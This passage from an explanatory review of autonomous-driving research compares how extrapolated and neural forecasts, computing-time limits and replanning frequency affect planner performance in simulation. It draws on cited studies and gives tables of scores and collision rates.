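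Present positions alone would probably not be enough either. If a car follows another with a gap of 20 m, both at 50 km/h, a planner that treats the leader as stationary calculates a collision in 1.4 s and brakes hard. A planner that also uses the leader's speed finds that the gap is constant.

Of these tests, the one of PDM-Closed with its usual forecast is therefore the closest to the fast-sensing idea. Ten times a second, the planner reads positions and speeds, extrapolates them, and replans without estimating anyone's intentions. On the common scenarios, it scores within a point of the same planner with perfect foresight. This supports the idea, at least for the traffic in this test.

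The traffic is easy to extrapolate. In reactive mode, vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule from 2000 that sets each one's acceleration to

a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²], where s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s* grows with speed. The constants are the smallest gap s₀, the headway T, the strongest acceleration a and the comfortable braking b. The rule doesn't model sideways movement or intentions, so it can't represent an impatient driver cutting in. Pedestrians replay their recorded movements in both modes, whatever the car does.

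Replayed vehicles behave like human-driven ones, but they cannot respond to the automated car. Choosing replayed or reactive traffic can change a result considerably. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scored 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in reactive traffic.

Forecasting how other cars will respond should help most when the car has to negotiate, as in merging. In *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving*, Villaflor, Yang and colleagues (2024) raised the success rate of simulated merges in dense traffic from 78.3% to 96.5% by making the forecasts of other cars depend on the planned merge.

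### Planners that can use a better forecast

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch et al., 2025) tested whether a forecast's value depends on the planner that receives it. The study used 50 nuPlan scenes in which the car and another road user would arrive within 3 s of each other at the point where their paths meet. The traffic followed its recorded movements.

One planner uses only the most likely path for each road user. The other is a contingency planner, which prepares a separate plan for each of several possible futures. All its plans start with the same movements, so the car can wait to choose a plan until it sees which future is happening.

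The table shows four of the compared forecasts. MTR is a large neural network, and MTR-Mini is a version with 86% fewer parameters. Scores are out of 100, with the share of scenes that ended in a collision in brackets.

| Forecast | Simple planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|
| True future | 74.6 (12%) | 88.1 (2%) |
| MTR | 69.7 (12%) | 81.8 (8%) |
| MTR-Mini | 69.7 (16%) | 85.0 (2%) |
| Extrapolation | 69.7 (18%) | 74.8 (4%) |

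With the simple planner, extrapolation tied with the best neural networks, although its forecasts were off by about 2.9 m on average and MTR's best guess was off by less than 1 m. Extrapolated forecasts change little from one step to the next, while a network's most likely path may switch back and forth. The simple planner follows every switch, which makes the ride jerky.

With the contingency planner, extrapolation performed worst of the forecasts. The networks predict several distinct futures, such as a neighbour staying in its lane or changing lanes, and this planner can prepare for each. The gap between extrapolation and the true future grew from 5 points with the simple planner to 13 with the contingency planner.

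With 50 scenes in the test, each collision adds 2 percentage points to the collision rate, so the rates differ by only a few collisions. Still, the scores suggest that PDM-Closed gained so little from the true future because most of its scenes were easier and it cannot keep several options open.

### A fast forecast against an accurate one

Forecasting also takes computing time. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared eight forecasting methods in a simulator with dense city traffic. For each method and time allowance, a car drove 50 random routes of 50 m. The driving score is the average of safety, speed and smoothness, each rescaled from 0 to 1.

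The simulator advances 0.03 s per step. In the strictest test, the planner had about that much real time to compute each decision. The other tests ran the simulation more slowly, which gave the planner about 0.33 s or 1 s of real time per decision, but the car still received a new decision every 0.03 s of simulated time.

| Forecast | Time to compute | Score with 0.03 s per step | Score with 0.33 s | Score with 1 s |
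|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM, a small neural network | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| LaneGCN, a network that uses the road map | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Search for similar past movements (Social KNN) | 248 ms | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

The constant-velocity model beat LaneGCN by 0.116 with little time. The difference shrank to 0.019 with a full second, and the LSTM slightly outperformed the constant-velocity model.

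The planner in this test, called DESPOT, compares many possible futures before each decision and needs forecasts for each of them. If it requests them one after another, a 1 ms method can supply about 30 in the strictest test, while LaneGCN can supply only one. A slow method therefore eliminates most of the planner's search, and is worth using only if its extra accuracy improves the decision more than the lost search would have.

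Constant acceleration, which is as quick to compute as constant velocity, did better with the longer allowances, so the result does not show that more accurate forecasts are useless. Tran and colleagues also found that a method's accuracy on recorded drives was a poor guide to how well the car drove with it, and that accuracy during the simulated drives was a much better one, because the car's own choices change what other road users do next. The trade-off between accuracy and computing time also depends on the computer, and faster processors since 2023 have made a 24 ms network easier to fit into the time available.

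These cars always had some forecast, as PDM-Closed did. When the cars had little time to respond, the best choice was the least computationally demanding forecast that used the other road users' measured speeds.

### Replanning too often

If forecasts are poor, a car can replan more often. Yadav and Meisen (2026) tested this in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* with a neural network that plans the car's own path for the next 6 s. The car followed each plan for 0.5 to 6 s before the network made a new one.

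One version learned in the usual way, from recorded human driving. The other also trained in simulation, where it followed its plan for 2 s, ended up slightly off the recorded path, and learned to plan its way back. Half of the surrounding vehicles in the simulation replayed their recordings, and a second network controlled the rest so that they could respond to the car.

The table gives collision rates over 6 s, in percent, for nuScenes (a public collection of recorded drives) and for a busy Frankfurt junction filmed by a drone. In these tests, all surrounding traffic moved as recorded.

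| New plan every | nuScenes, usual training | nuScenes, trained on own mistakes | Junction, usual training | Junction, trained on own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| 2 s | 2.49 | 2.18 | 3.19 | 1.33 |
| 1 s | 2.74 | 2.00 | 10.13 | 2.08 |
| 0.5 s | 3.95 | 3.10 | 14.04 | 5.81 |

With a new plan every second, the new training cut collisions by 27% on nuScenes and by 79% at the junction. The versions with and without the new training both still got worse when they replanned every 0.5 s. At the junction, even the version with the new training did best when it replanned every 3 s or less often.

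The likely cause is that errors build up. Each new plan starts from wherever the last one left the car, and a network trained only on good human driving has had few examples of being off course. Its next plan is then slightly worse, and frequent replanning repeats this more often. The problem seems specific to these networks and their training, because PDM-Closed replans every 0.1 s and scores well.

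Yadav and Meisen credit part of the improvement to traffic that responds to the car. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a companion study from the same group, reports the same comparison but interprets it differently. The simulated vehicles knew their recorded destinations and mostly retraced their recorded paths without reacting. With replayed traffic alone, training on the network's own mistakes lowered the nuScenes rate at one plan per second from 2.74% to 2.24%, about two-thirds of the full improvement. At 0.5 s, replayed traffic did as well as the mixture. Most of the gain therefore came from the network learning to recover from its own mistakes.

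*Rethinking Closed-loop Planning Framework for Imitation-based Model Integrating Prediction and Planning* (Guo, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to check the road often without replanning as often. The network scored 84.2 on Val14 when it replanned every 0.1 s, and 88.9 when it kept each plan for up to 2 s, with a monitor that checked for danger and could trigger a new plan at once. With constant replanning, successive plans did not join smoothly, and the car ran off the road more often, especially in turns. Keeping plans longer without the monitor led to more collisions. *PlanAgent* (2024), which uses a large language model as the planner, also did best when it called the model every 2 s.

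None of these driving studies varied both the quality of the forecasts and the replanning rate. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (2026) varied both in a robot block-pushing task. The robot completed more tasks when it replanned at every step than at every fourth step. Slower replanning reduced the number of completed tasks about as much for a planner with an exact model of the block's motion as for one with an imperfect learned model, so the benefit of frequent replanning did not come mainly from correcting bad forecasts.

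Part of the benefit of replanning four times as often came from extra computation, because the faster planner also searched more in total. When the slower planner searched more each time it replanned, the difference nearly disappeared, although the margin of error was wide. A similar test for cars would have to keep the total amount of search constant to separate the benefit of fresh sensor data from that of extra computation.

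### Planners that make no explicit forecast

Some recent planners trained by reinforcement learning have no separate forecasting step. They learn by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. The trained network chooses an action from the current scene without having to output predictions of where other road users will be.

Planners of this kind now match or beat PDM-Closed on the common scenarios. *TerraZero* (2026) describes one trained entirely through self-play, meaning that it practised in traffic driven by copies of itself. It outscored the benchmark's previous leaders on Val14 with reactive traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) reports Val14 scores of 93.7 to 95.2 for several self-play versions of its planner, which drove alongside up to ten copies.

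Other researchers have removed forecasting from planners, and the driving got worse. *ProDrive* (2026) found that a planner drove less safely and made less progress without its model of how the scene would develop, and *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) found a similar loss of safety and accuracy. Removing a part that the rest of a system relies on tends to worsen performance, so these results do not rule out that a planner designed to work without forecasting could drive well.

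Reinforcement learning does not get rid of prediction, though. It adjusts the network to choose actions with a high expected total reward,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. Slowing down beside a parked van earns a higher total only if, in training, something sometimes came out from behind such vans. The network has learned what tends to happen next, even though it never states a forecast.

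If so, the network should drive worse when others behave differently from the traffic in its training, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found this pattern. It tested PDM and a self-play planner in eight kinds of simulated traffic. In scenarios chosen for their interactions, the self-play planner beat PDM in all eight, while PDM did better on the routine driving of Val14. But the self-play planner caused the fewest collisions among copies of itself, substantially more in every other kind of traffic, and the most among vehicles that replayed recorded driving.
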